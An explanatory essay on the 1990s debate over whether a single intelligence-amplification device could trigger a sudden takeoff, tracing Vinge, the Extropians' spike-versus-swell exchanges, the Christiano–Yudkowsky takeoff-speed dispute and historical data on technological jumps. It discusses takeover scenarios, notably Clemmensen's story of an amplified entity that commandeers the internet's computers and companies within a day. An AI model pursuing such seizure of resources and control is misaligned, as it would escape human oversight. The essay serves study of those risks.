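# Could one intelligence-amplification device set off a sudden takeoff?

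## Intelligence amplification and the 1990s debate about a singularity

Intelligence amplification (IA) means using tools, brain interfaces, drugs or biology to raise the problem-solving power of a person, or of a person working with a machine. An artificial intelligence (AI) system works on a problem by itself, whereas IA makes a human more capable of solving it. During the 1990s, a loose circle of futurists, novelists and computer scientists argued about what would happen if IA ever worked very well, and part of their argument concerned a single hypothetical inventor.

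Suppose an engineer builds a brain interface that makes her much better at engineering, including at designing brain interfaces. Wearing it, she designs an improved model in half the time the first one took, and the improved model helps her build a third. Her colleagues have no such device. She might leave the rest of the world behind within the year, or she might end up with a very good device, a few profitable years and many imitators.

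Her loop is a case of recursive self-improvement, in which a more capable designer uses its added capability to improve itself or its tools again. If such a loop goes from roughly human to far superhuman capability, the change is called a hard takeoff if it takes hours to months and a soft takeoff if it takes years to decades. A loop can also stall after a few rounds.

### From amplified muscle to the intelligence explosion

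The idea of an amplifier for the mind goes back at least to Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist with a mathematical bent, started from muscle. A workman of his day supplied about a tenth of a horsepower himself and had a thousand at his disposal, an amplification of ten thousand. Apply the same ratio to an ordinary IQ of 100 and the result is an IQ of a million. (The figure is only an illustration. IQ ranks people against one another, and nobody could say what a score of a million meant.)

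Ashby proposed to amplify selection. He argued that random activity will eventually produce every answer, so intelligence lies in selecting the right one, and that this selection can happen in two stages. In his example, a man who knows two plumbers decides which one to ring. That choice takes one bit, the information in a single yes-or-no answer. His secretary then finds the plumber's number among 50,000 in the directory, which takes 15.6 bits. The small selection sets off a much larger one, much as a stoker with a shovel sets off the power of a steam engine.

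Ashby also calculated how long such a search could take, though. A problem with a thousand components, each with a hundred possible values, has 100<sup>1000</sup> combinations. A machine that tested a trillion of them every second would need a number of years almost two thousand digits long. If the solver can settle the components one by one, the same problem takes 100,000 trials, or a little over a day at one trial a second. How useful an amplifier is therefore depends on the structure of the problem as well as the power of the machine, and for some problems a trillionfold gain in speed makes practically no difference.

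Ashby's machine is closer to AI than to IA by the definition given above, because the machine does most of the selecting. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence Amplification*, a reference entry that follows Ashby, defines the term as a process whose power of selection exceeds the intelligence of whatever controls it. Ashby also drew a distinction in passing that matters more for the inventor's case. He separated our problem, which is to design and build the machine, from the problem we want the machine to solve. His running example of the machine's problem was to find an organisation of society with fewer than 100,000 unemployed and fewer than ten violent crimes a week. A machine that solved this problem would be extremely useful, but solving it would not produce a better machine.

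The American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960), in *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, proposed something more modest, a close partnership in which people would set the goals and frame the hypotheses while computers did the routine work. He placed this partnership between tools that merely extend an arm or an eye and the AI programs that were then beginning to prove theorems. His evidence was a record of his own working hours in the spring and summer of 1957. About 85 per cent of what he counted as thinking time went on getting into a position to think. He spent hours plotting graphs, or telling an assistant how to plot them, and saw the answer as soon as they were done.

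Licklider admitted that this was a sample of one, and he hoped he was not typical. If his figure is right, a machine that did all of the clerical 85 per cent instantly would let him get through nearly seven times as much work, and no later improvement to its clerical speed would add anything. He did not expect the partnership to last, because he thought machines would probably outdo the brain at most things eventually. An Air Force study group had guessed that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. Licklider allowed five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, but added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

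The British mathematician I. J. Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, including better versions of itself. In Ashby's terms, the machine's problem would then be the same as the designer's. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

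The first part of this is sound, given the definition, but it doesn't establish that there would be an "explosion". A machine that can design a better one might make only a small improvement or take a long time to do it, and a series of ever-improving machines can level off if each improves on the last by a smaller margin. Good gave no rate of improvement. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and no one did.

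Good's argument also depends on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine. He defined it as better than any person at every intellectual activity, which includes designing machines. An intelligence-amplification device might improve its inventor's memory, arithmetic or patience with long proofs without making her any better at designing the next device. For the loop to start, the device has to improve the skills that were used to create it. Good thought that nobody could design an ultraintelligent machine without understanding more about the human brain, or human thought, or both, so those skills might include a lot of neuroscience.

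### Vinge's four routes

The word "singularity" entered the discussion mainly through Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, who presented an essay on the subject at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, used the word for the creation of greater-than-human intelligence and the change that follows from it. He saw four ways of getting there:

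- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that, together with their users, "wake up" as such an entity
- interfaces so intimate that the people using them count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

The first three depend on computer hardware, and he based his dates on its steady progress. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030.

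This report takes its contrast between IA and AI from Vinge, who used the term IA broadly. He counted every improvement in people's access to information as a small amplification. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. The projects he considered promising included mixed teams of humans and computers at chess tournaments, software for running meetings, and the internet, which he thought was vastly underestimated. Direct links to the brain were a more distant prospect. He thought even 100 bits a second would greatly help stroke victims, and that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits a second if anyone could place the electrodes precisely enough.

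He also thought IA was very likely a much easier way to reach superhuman ability than pure AI. Evolution already solved the hardest problems in producing the human brain, so building on it ought to be easier than working out what we are and then constructing all of it from scratch. This argument is reasonable for the starting point but weaker for what comes afterwards, because engineers can change or copy a program far more readily than they can a brain, and ease of modification matters a great deal in a loop that has to run many times.

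Vinge expected the change to be fast because he thought greater intelligence would speed up progress, and nothing would stop that progress from including the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a shorter timescale each time. His best analogy came from evolution. Animals adapt at roughly the pace of natural selection, which has to try everything out in the real world, whereas humans can run the trial in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran such simulations even faster would be as different from people as people are from the lower animals. He thought the old rules might go "in the blink of an eye", and wondered what the world would look like months or even days later. The original symposium text, mirrored as *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, also referred readers to a story by the novelist Greg Bear in which the major changes take hours.

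The comparison with animals shows that a new way of solving problems can bring an enormous jump in speed. But a runaway depends on how long each later jump would take, which the comparison doesn't show because it covers only one.

A second difficulty is that the story of the lone inventor takes its method from one of Vinge's scenarios and its speed from another. The method is IA, which Vinge describes as gradual and mostly unnoticed, advancing with every better screen and faster connection. The speed comes from the sudden event he imagines, in which AI researchers tweak parameters in a model that had been catatonic until then. Vinge did see one danger in amplifying individuals, that it "creates a rather sinister elite", but he attributed this to the competitive instincts humans have inherited and did not estimate how far ahead such an elite could get.

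He also described how the singularity might fail to happen. If brains turned out to be far more powerful than most of his colleagues believed, people would be unable to automate the design work that better hardware required. Hardware progress would then flatten early in the twenty-first century, leaving excellent machines but no runaway improvement.

### The 1998 discussion

Much of the debate took place by email. The Extropy Institute ran a mailing list for people who called themselves Extropians. Its president, Max More, wrote in *Re: Nextropians*, a message of June 1999, that the list had begun "in 1991 or 1992". The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers, scientists and libertarians who opposed entropy and favoured boundless growth. They were a very receptive audience for the idea of a singularity. *An interactive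 version of the extropians mailing list* names the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became known for his warnings about AI, among the notable members.

The economist Robin Hanson, another member, complained in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that conversations about the singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In 1998 he invited 34 people to write comments on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge answered each of them. From 6 to 20 September, anyone could join a debate on the Extropians list.

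The thirteen commenters included three science fiction writers, Gregory Benford, David Brin and Damien Broderick, as well as the physicist Michael Nielsen and Anders Sandberg, who wrote about how technologies spread. The other eight were Bostrom, More, Yudkowsky, Hanson himself, Alexander Chislenko, Peter McCluskey, Mitchell Porter and Damien Sullivan. Good and the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky were invited but did not comment. Neither did the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long, whose views on growth would have been useful. Dan Clemmensen, who was also invited but did not comment, set out the case for a lone inventor with an amplifying device that same year.

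The participants often meant different things by "singularity". Some meant a moment when progress becomes almost vertical, others a horizon past which nobody can see, and others the transformation of humans into something else. McCluskey wanted to drop the word altogether because it suggests to a mathematician that a quantity goes to infinity. Vinge conceded that this was probably the term's greatest weakness and said he had never meant to suggest infinity. He repeated in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* that a singularity is a place where some regularity breaks down, and that nothing has to become infinite there.

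Bostrom did the most to clear this up, by separating three claims that Vinge seemed to combine. His comment is one of eight reprinted in Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013), *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. "Verticality" is the claim that technological development will at some point become extremely fast. "Superintelligence" is the claim that minds well beyond the human level will come into existence. "Unpredictability" is the claim that beyond a certain point nobody can know what the world will be like, which Bostrom thought much too strong. One of these claims can be true without the others. For example, he expected nanotechnology without superintelligence to progress very fast by present standards but still fall short of a singularity, because designing complicated machines would remain hard.

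Most of the critics questioned unpredictability. Vinge noted in his reply that the commenters mostly doubted that superhumans would be unknowable, whereas people outside the group usually doubted that anyone could build a human-level mind at all. Fewer critics questioned speed, though More and Hanson both disputed it, and Hanson argued that design tasks get harder as designers get smarter. Vinge's defence on this point was weak, since he called verticality a plausible side effect of superintelligence and based that "mostly" on analogy with past progress.

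Vinge expected a superfast transition but hoped for a slow one. A soft takeoff would be "ever so much safer", he wrote, and one of the few really deadly developments he could think of was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that whoever got there first would win for good. He also gave his critics a possible reason he was wrong. Moore's Law is the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, and in what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to it, the best software anyone can write improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold gain in computing power would then add the same fixed amount of useful ability, and a feedback loop that needs ever larger gains would stall. Vinge did not claim this was true, but he thought it would be the most likely explanation if the transition had not happened by 2050.

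Definitions kept multiplying, and Sandberg (2009) reviewed many of them along with their growth models. According to a more recent philosophical critique, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, any such claim must name a quantity, say that it will grow at an accelerating rate, and say that the acceleration will cause a break in human history. The inventor's case needs only Bostrom's first claim, the one about speed. She does not have to become incomprehensible to her neighbours, and it hardly matters whether anyone calls her superintelligent. The quantity is her power to produce better amplifiers, and its growth must accelerate fast enough that everyone else's efforts cannot keep up.

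## The argument that one inventor could outrun everyone else

Clemmensen (1996), in *Paths to the Singularity*, argued that a singularity would most likely begin with growth of this kind. He later lost the essay, but Damien Broderick had kept a copy and reposted it to a mailing list in January 2002. The essay is short and rather loosely argued, but Clemmensen described the device he had in mind and estimated how long each phase of the takeoff would last. He defended the idea on the Extropians list for nearly two years against Hanson, Sandberg and others.

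### One person, one computer and the internet

Clemmensen doubted most of the technologies that other people had proposed. He did not see how genetic engineering could produce cleverer people quickly. Neural implants would help only if the brain had untapped potential that a better connection could release, which he regarded as unproven. AI research had been disappointing, and he thought major gaps remained. He preferred a collaboration between a computer and one or more people. The people would set goals, recognise patterns and make decisions, while the computer would store information, calculate and present the results. Licklider had suggested much the same division of labour in 1960.

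Clemmensen thought the device would probably need no hardware beyond an existing screen, speakers, a joystick and a microphone. Flight simulators and the video game *Doom* already presented information as fast as a player could absorb it. The missing part was software that could turn a technical problem into a moving three-dimensional picture for the user to steer through.

He defined intelligence as "technical creativity", and the combined entity needed only modestly more of it than the cleverest human. It would then rewrite its own software until it was making the best possible use of every computer on the internet, which he thought would take a few hours at most. Next it would buy control of suitable companies, order new machine tools and use those to build more. He estimated that a human-level mind could organise this in a few days to three weeks, and that the entity might do it in hours.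 After that it would build machinery with atomic precision, and he declined to predict further. He expected it to discover within an hour whatever humanity could discover in the next five years.

In May 1998 Clemmensen argued that the first superintelligence would very likely be one person working with a computer. It could rapidly augment the computer part of itself, so he saw no reason to expect a second before the first had taken over the world. Two months later he added that it would probably grow by adding more computers over the network rather than more people.

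Clemmensen emphasised computers because nobody knows how to redesign a brain. In September 1996 he had agreed with Hanson that people and companies can do little to augment themselves. But he thought an entity with a large computer component was different, because engineers already understand how computers work and the entity could reprogram itself.

But Clemmensen recognised in the essay that this has a limit. Better software gets more out of the existing machines only until they are running as well as they can. The few hours on the internet would therefore raise output once, without raising its growth rate afterwards, unless the entity could also get new hardware made very quickly.

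In October 1996 Clemmensen retold the scenario as a story, which Hanson quoted in his reply. A graduate student, probably at MIT, is programming at two in the morning when he should be studying for an English exam. He connects a decision-support program to a knowledge base and a graphical display, and as a first trial has it optimise itself. He uses the improved version to optimise the operating system, then the workstations in his dormitory, then the campus, then the web. By the end of the trading day he controls a collection of companies on the New York Stock Exchange.

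Hanson called this very unrealistic. People had been using computers to improve computers for half a century and growth had stayed relatively steady, so Clemmensen needed to explain why the takeoff hadn't already happened. Clemmensen answered, in a passage Hanson quoted three days later, that the internet had not yet reached critical mass, or that one particular piece of software was still missing. Hanson considered this wishful thinking.

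Clemmensen later compared the computers on the internet to pure water cooled below its freezing point, which stays liquid until a slight disturbance makes it freeze instantly. The right program would act as that disturbance.

The comparison explains how a takeoff could arrive without warning, but it also makes the theory very hard to test. A thermometer can show whether water is below its freezing point, but nobody knew the equivalent figure for the internet, so another uneventful year could always mean that the right program hadn't turned up yet. Clemmensen did make one testable prediction. In August 1996 he wrote that work on software tools and visual displays would lead to the singularity within ten years. It had not happened by August 2006.

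### What the conclusion needs

Clemmensen wrote several short versions of his argument. In September 1996 he gave three assumptions: speed and knowledge are important components of intelligence, computers can increase both in existing people, and a more intelligent researcher can work out how to increase intelligence further. These are enough for a feedback loop, but they don't establish that one person would leave everyone else behind. For that, the argument needs five premises:

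1. Someone builds a device that makes its user far better at technical problems than anyone without it.
2. The improvement extends to the work of designing such devices.
3. Each better device brings the next one sooner.
4. Nothing outside the loop, such as manufacturing or slow experiments, holds it back.
5. Rivals cannot copy the device or catch up in some other way before the inventor is out of reach.

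If any one of these is false, the conclusion fails even if the other four are true, though something weaker usually survives.

If the original device gives only a small gain, a loop is still possible because small gains can compound. But the loop starts from roughly ordinary ability and takes a long time to become noticeable, and by then other people will have tools of about the same quality. Progress in general might speed up a lot, with no one far ahead.

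If the device doesn't help its inventor design amplifiers, she might still become rich or make discoveries in chemistry, but her next amplifier would take as long as it would have without the device, so the gain would again be one-off. Clemmensen's choice of software helps his argument, because few other products are used to make more of their own kind. He noted that performance-monitoring tools, which find the most heavily used parts of a program, could show the entity which parts of its own code to improve. But half of his entity is a person, and better code doesn't improve that half. If she still has to set the goals and make the decisions, the time this takes her will eventually account for most of the delay, as it would have for Licklider once a machine had taken over his clerical work.

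Much of Clemmensen's argument with Hanson was about the premise that each device brings the next one sooner. In October 1996 Hanson pointed out that they had both accepted feedback long ago, that it happens with all technological growth, and that they disagreed only about rates. Clemmensen replied that the computer would contribute substantially to the entity's intelligence, that computers were improving exponentially, and that a more intelligent entity could develop amplifiers faster.

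Hanson answered that various measures of computer cost and speed had improved at a roughly constant rate for about four decades, even though the industry had hired many more researchers, who knew more than their predecessors and had far more computers to work with. He asked how intelligent a researcher would have to be to change that rate. Clemmensen said that the effect would begin with the first joint human-computer entity. Hanson said he had no idea what this meant if a person using a computer in 1996 did not already count as one.

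Hanson had the stronger argument in this exchange, but his evidence is less decisive than it looks. He conceded that the extra research might have been speeding up progress while the design problem slowly got harder, so that the two effects roughly cancelled out. In that case, a sudden and very large increase in research ability could outpace the rising difficulty, at least for a while. If it didn't, the inventor would still get a series of better devices, but at a steady or slowing pace. She might build a considerable lead over ten or twenty years, as a successful company sometimes does, without anything resembling a takeoff.

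The loop might also depend on something that it cannot speed up. Her progress would then be rapid at first, but would slow to the pace of the slowest necessary input. In Clemmensen's scenario, the crucial stage is the second, when the entity has to turn money and designs into working machinery. He gave no precedent for buying companies and retooling their factories within three weeks. If this took three years, the entity would spend most of that time as a very capable program waiting for its machinery.

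Even if everything else goes as Clemmensen expected, many people will take part in the runaway if rivals can copy the device in time. Clemmensen ruled this out mainly because nobody can reproduce a device in an afternoon. That reason fails if the process takes years, so the premise about rivals depends heavily on the ones about acceleration and bottlenecks. His story also suggests a second reason, which he didn't develop. The student takes over everybody's computers, so a rival would have nothing left to run a copy on.

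Sandberg had already questioned this in 1996, noting that people on the list seemed to assume a superintelligence would appear out of nowhere, typically when a workstation at MIT transcended overnight. In a passage Clemmensen quoted on 10 September, Sandberg argued that minds below the human level would come first, then human-level ones, then moderately better ones. By the time anyone built a superintelligence, there would be plenty of enhanced minds around, and people would know roughly what to expect. Even a superintelligence would have limitations and would not be "a single giant among lilliputs".

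Clemmensen replied that this was plausible but his own scenario was more likely. He argued that the experimenter would be trying to build a superintelligence, so the experiment would probably lead to a rapid gain. He presumed that Sandberg's weaker minds were AI programs without a human component, and he did not think AI was the likely route.

This doesn't really answer the objection, because Sandberg's point applies just as well to people with computers. Ordinary ingredients would make the device easier to copy as well as to invent. The point also fits Clemmensen's own essay, where one of the advantages he claimed for collaborative software was that people could develop it incrementally and put each stage to use immediately. If so, thousands of people would be using slightly worse versions when the decisive one appeared, and some of them would be trying to improve theirs.

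Doubts about the premises add up quickly. Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the conclusion about a one-in-three chance.

### Spike and swell

When the argument came up again in May 1998, Clemmensen made it more cautiously. On 6 May he admitted that his scenario involved at least three separate choices: how many people begin the transition, how fast it goes and how many superintelligences exist afterwards. He had chosen one person, an instant transition and one superintelligence, without spending much time on the alternatives. He still gave pure AI a probability near zero and thought a single human was the most likely starting point, but he now considered his case against larger groups weaker. He thought a laboratory workgroup or even an internet mailing list could begin the transition.

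Sandberg replied two days later. He agreed that human-computer collaboration was the most likely path to superintelligence, but he was "very sceptical" that a single breakthrough would let its initiator leave everyone else behind. He argued that nothing like that had happened before, and that it was not clear that one amplifying invention would make a stronger one much easier to invent. Even if it did, a different problem could limit progress. For example, a system for designing software might improve rapidly until its user interface held it back, and the next advance would then have to come from interface research.

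He also doubted that a small group could know enough to build a superintelligence. No single person can build a car from scratch, because it takes mining, refining, metalworking, electronics, chemistry and more. In an industrial economy, this knowledge is spread across thousands of people. Building a superintelligence might require neuroscience, hardware design, psychology and economics, among other fields. Hiring one expert in each wouldn't be enough, he thought, because it might take a whole community testing different solutions in parallel.

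Sandberg still expected the process to be very fast by historical standards. He thought it would take a few years, because hardware takes time to build, mistakes would slow it down and people sleep for a third of the day. He likened the idea of an inventor becoming a god the day after his discovery to a story he wrote in the third grade. From far enough away, it might look as if a small fraction of humanity had transcended almost at once, but up close it would be a movement of more than a few thousand people.

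On 9 May Clemmensen named his own scenario the "spike" and Sandberg's the "swell", and compared them on the three choices he had identified:

| | Spike | Swell |
|---|---|---|
| Who begins the transition | One person, or at most a few | A large part of the research community, or perhaps society as a whole |
| How long it takes | Days or weeks | Perhaps a decade |
| Superintelligences afterwards | One | Probably many |

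Sandberg called this a good summary, although his own estimate the day before had been "a few years". In the list discussion that September, Yudkowsky combined the choices differently, pairing the speed of a spike with a very large team at the start. He claimed that with computing power equal to a human brain and the help of a Manhattan Project, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. He put the singularity between one hour and one year after that.

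Clemmensen thought the spike and the swell differed mainly in what an amplifier would do. In a spike, the amplified person uses her new ability to find whatever is holding her back and fix it herself. In a swell, the problems are harder, and each one needs its own laboratory of specialists. If researchers on human-computer interfaces discover an amplifying technique, they publish it, and networking researchers use it to solve the next problem in computer networking, rather than the discoverers solving it themselves.

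Sandberg accepted this but added that a spike requires amplifying general intelligence, or at least something that the user can quickly apply to new fields. He expected amplifiers mainly to improve particular skills. An inventor who ran into a hardware problem might have to learn nanotechnology from scratch. Giving the amplifier to people who already knew the field could well be quicker, but it would end her monopoly. Sandberg told another member of the list that in a swell, anyone who adopted the tools and could use them could join in.

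Sandberg did see one obstacle to sharing. An interface might become so personal over time that a new user would have to grow into it. He raised this as a practical problem for the swell, but it also gives some support to the spike. If colleagues need five years to become good with the device, the inventor has a five-year head start even if she publishes everything.

Clemmensen and Sandberg had already disagreed about teams in October 1996. Clemmensen wrote that a large group is not much more intelligent than its most intelligent member. Sandberg replied that this depends largely on the task, and that a group becomes much more efficient when people can divide up the work, which is why corporations exist. Both can be right, because a group may be no better than its best member at having one difficult idea, but it can easily divide the work of testing a hundred ideas. Building a better amplifier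 probably involves both kinds of work.

Clemmensen admitted that history supported the swell. Movable type, the computer and the graphical user interface had all amplified intelligence, and none had led to a spike. He replied that history could not be a guide, because a spike can only happen once. Sandberg agreed that the spike's supporters could argue this, since no earlier technique had been as powerful as the ones they imagined. This is a fair answer to the claim that the past rules out a spike, but it gives no reason to expect one, and the history still shows that such inventions tend to spread widely.

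Broderick (1998), in *Spike or Swell*, complained that Clemmensen had changed the meaning of "spike." Broderick had called his book *The Spike* because he wanted a memorable synonym for Vinge's singularity, and he did not expect the change to come overnight or even within a year. Sandberg replied that the word worked well enough for their discussion, which was only about speed and bootstrapping, not whether anyone could see past the event.

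### Slow, then explosive

Vinge gave his own view of amplification that September, in a message that Hanson forwarded to the list and included in a selection of posts by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998). Vinge went back over the routes in his 1993 essay and saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff from AI. He agreed that IA might be slow to develop, but thought it could be explosive once it happened and could "sneak up on us" from research that had not seemed relevant.

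He then ranked the possibilities from most to least probable, though he said it was really foolish to bet. A very hard takeoff from finely distributed computer systems came first. Second was no singularity at all, because people would never get beyond software engineering and would fail to manage complexity. IA tied for third with what he called Metaman, the idea that humanity and its machines are gradually becoming one great organism. He expected that takeoff to be very gentle, and recalled that someone in the audience at a 1982 conference thought it had happened centuries ago.

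Vinge attached no numbers to the list, and an exasperated Hanson complained the same day that Vinge had dramatic opinions about how fast change would come but was unwilling to elaborate on or defend them. Even so, the ranking gives Clemmensen little support. Vinge considered a very fast transition the most likely outcome, but he expected it to come from a great many connected devices. He thought a singularity produced by amplification was less likely than no singularity.

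He also describes IA, unlike the spike, as developing slowly before it becomes explosive. If he is right, other people will have years to buy, copy or improve on the early devices, and many of them will be close behind the inventor when the explosive phase begins. She could still pull ahead if the decisive improvement came from a field that none of them had been following.

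## Whether progress comes from one breakthrough or many small ones

To get ahead of everyone else, the inventor first needs a device far better than what her colleagues use. She might build one from a single idea if one insight can be worth decades of ordinary work. But if large gains need thousands of small insights, she would have to collect most of them herself, and other people in her field would have nearly as many.

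Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about this on the Extropians list in September 1998. They were discussing a "seed AI" (Yudkowsky's name for a program that would rewrite its own code), not a brain interface. But Yudkowsky acknowledged that a flaw such as "no big wins in intelligence" would probably apply to any version of the singularity.

### Five big wins

Yudkowsky expected a seed AI to advance in "sharp snaps and bottlenecks". In his view, each gain in intelligence either makes the program efficient enough to produce another gain or it doesn't. He thought slow improvement would come only from human programmers or extra computing power. He saw the same pattern in the history of AI, with a few big wins among a great many useless failures. He named five wins: the speech-recognition program HEARSAY II, David Marr's theory of vision, neural networks, the analogy-making program Copycat, and Douglas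 Lenat's EURISKO, which used rules of thumb to improve its own rules of thumb.

Hanson (1998), in *Singularity*, replied that if half a dozen insights accounted for most of the progress in AI, someone could write them all on one short page, and anyone who understood the page would be nearly as good an AI programmer as anyone else. He said this was very far from true and concluded that progress needs many small insights, which take years of reading and experience to accumulate. He added that Lenat himself had drawn this lesson from EURISKO. Lenat believed researchers had already found most of the big wins, and had gone on to collect small pieces of knowledge in a project called CYC.

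Yudkowsky promptly wrote the page, giving each of his five wins one sentence. He also summarized general relativity in two sentences, and said that understanding them takes years. He said that Lenat was wrong and that CYC had failed all its major goals.

Yudkowsky showed that the ideas fit on a page, but this answers only half of the test. Hanson argued that reading the page doesn't make anyone an expert. If two sentences take years to understand, most of that time goes to learning the ideas they depend on, and Yudkowsky agreed that these are largely small insights. An inventor could still have the one big idea that everybody else has missed, but she would need the small insights first, and the people who share them are the ones best placed to understand what she has done.

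Peter McCluskey doubted that the five wins were really wins. He wrote that research on neural networks had begun in the 1940s, and that it was still hard to prove the networks had helped. He argued that if advances like these produced the singularity, the average person would take about a century to notice.

He was wrong about neural networks, which are the basis of all the leading AI systems today. But about seventy years passed between the first research and the boom of the 2010s, while other people developed better training methods, much more data and vastly faster chips. Yudkowsky was right that the idea was important, but Hanson was right that one big idea isn't enough, since the people who had this one first did not get far ahead of everyone else.

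Later that month the two came closer to agreement. Hanson accepted that AI had seen some big wins, but thought that most had come early and that a few others had to wait for faster computers. In his view, none was large enough to make AI programs ten times as productive on average. Yudkowsky broadly agreed with this account of the field so far, but was sure that some big wins remained. Hanson asked if he knew how common it was for young people entering AI to believe they had found the design that would change everything. Yudkowsky said that he knew this and hoped to be an exception.

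John Clark, another member of the list, questioned whether the number of insights mattered. He asked what would happen if progress needed a billion small ones but people started finding them astronomically faster. The question is fair, because a project that needs a thousand insights takes less than three years at one a day. Hanson replied that he would first have to hear why the rate should rise so much. He granted that an AI able to change itself directly would improve faster, all else being equal, but the dispute was over how much faster and whether all else was equal.

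Clark's point applies only once the inventor has a powerful device. To build the first one, she has to find the insights it requires at the ordinary human rate.

### A slightly worse version first

Twenty years later Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, gave a more general argument against sudden jumps in his essay *Takeoff Speeds*. Yudkowsky commented on passages from the essay in September 2021, and Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) reproduce his comments next to those passages.

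Christiano argued that before anyone has an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will probably have a slightly worse one, and that the slightly worse one would change the world almost as much. He expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. World output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, so even Christiano's "slow takeoff" would be far faster than current growth.

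His argument is partly economic. Suppose a company could raise enough money to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, half that sum would probably have paid for a weaker one that could transform the world but not take it over. That system would have earned its owner enormous profits in those six months, so someone would have built it. This gives a commercial reason for Sandberg's view that many enhanced minds would already exist when the decisive device appeared.

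Yudkowsky agreed that precursors nearly always exist but denied that they have nearly the same effect as the inventions they precede. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their first successful aeroplane, but these were not aeroplanes that flew 80 per cent slower. Nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The first nuclear pile was almost critical an hour before it became critical, but it had very little use in that state.

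Yudkowsky used the example of a nuclear chain reaction to answer Christiano's claim that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. In a pile of uranium, each atom that splits releases neutrons that can split other atoms. If each split leads on average to 0.999 more, the reaction dies away, and if it leads to 1.001 more, the reaction grows. After ten thousand rounds, this difference of 0.2 per cent leaves the first reaction at about one 22,000th of its original size and the second at about 22,000 times its original size.

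Yudkowsky's other main example was human evolution. He argued that chimpanzees have at least 95 per cent of humans' "brain tech" but far less than 10 per cent of their effect on the world. Christiano had already argued in his essay that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, and that a quantity nobody is trying to improve can change very abruptly, whereas AI developers will try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. Yudkowsky replied that, whatever evolution was selecting for, it produced human abilities by adding fairly few genes to an animal much like a chimpanzee. He concluded that there must be designs in which a small change brings a huge range of new abilities, and that engineers might come across one.

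He has the stronger argument about what is possible, but one example doesn't show how common such designs are. The change in that example was also very slow. Hanson had pointed out in 1998 that the early human breakthroughs were quick only compared with a million years, and that the number of Cro-Magnons did not increase a hundredfold in a few years.

The nuclear comparison is weaker than it looks for the first device. A nuclear pile just below the threshold produces little useful power, so nobody had a reason to sell one. An amplifier just below the threshold might double an engineer's output, and people would pay a great deal for that even if it never helped anyone design a successor. Yudkowsky thought regulation and slow adoption would keep precursors from affecting the economy much, and a brain implant would certainly need official approval. But the inventor's rivals are researchers,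 who tend to get new tools early.

A slightly better device could therefore start a runaway even if earlier models could not. The runaway would be sudden, but many other people would be only a small improvement away from starting one too. Yudkowsky's thresholds make a feedback loop more plausible, but they don't make it likely that the first device will be far ahead of everything else.

### Jumps in the history of technology

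Christiano and Yudkowsky both relied on a handful of examples. AI Impacts, a research project that studies the likely course of AI, set out to collect more. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until April 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to chess programs.

The researchers deliberately looked for jumps in progress. They began with inventions that sounded revolutionary and took suggestions from other people. Discover magazine reported that they offered between $50 and $500 for a strong example. For each invention, they picked something measurable, such as the pounds of cotton a person could gin in a day, and looked for historical data on it.

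They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. Suppose a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new machine that reaches 800 units has delivered a hundred years of progress in five, so it counts as a jump of 95 years. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least a hundred years, and robust if, in their judgement, it was clearly outside any reasonable continuation of the trend. Ten events produced a jump that was both:

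| Event | What jumped | Approximate size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of ship | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
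| Paris Gun, First World War | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Length of bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | 500 |
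| The superconductor YBa<sub>2</sub>Cu<sub>3</sub>O<sub>7</sub>, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one jump of this kind, but *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) shows that several were less impressive than their size suggests. The first telegraph cable worked for about a month and took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship would have been faster for a message of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship but ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell 25 miles up but was accurate enough only for targets the size of a city.

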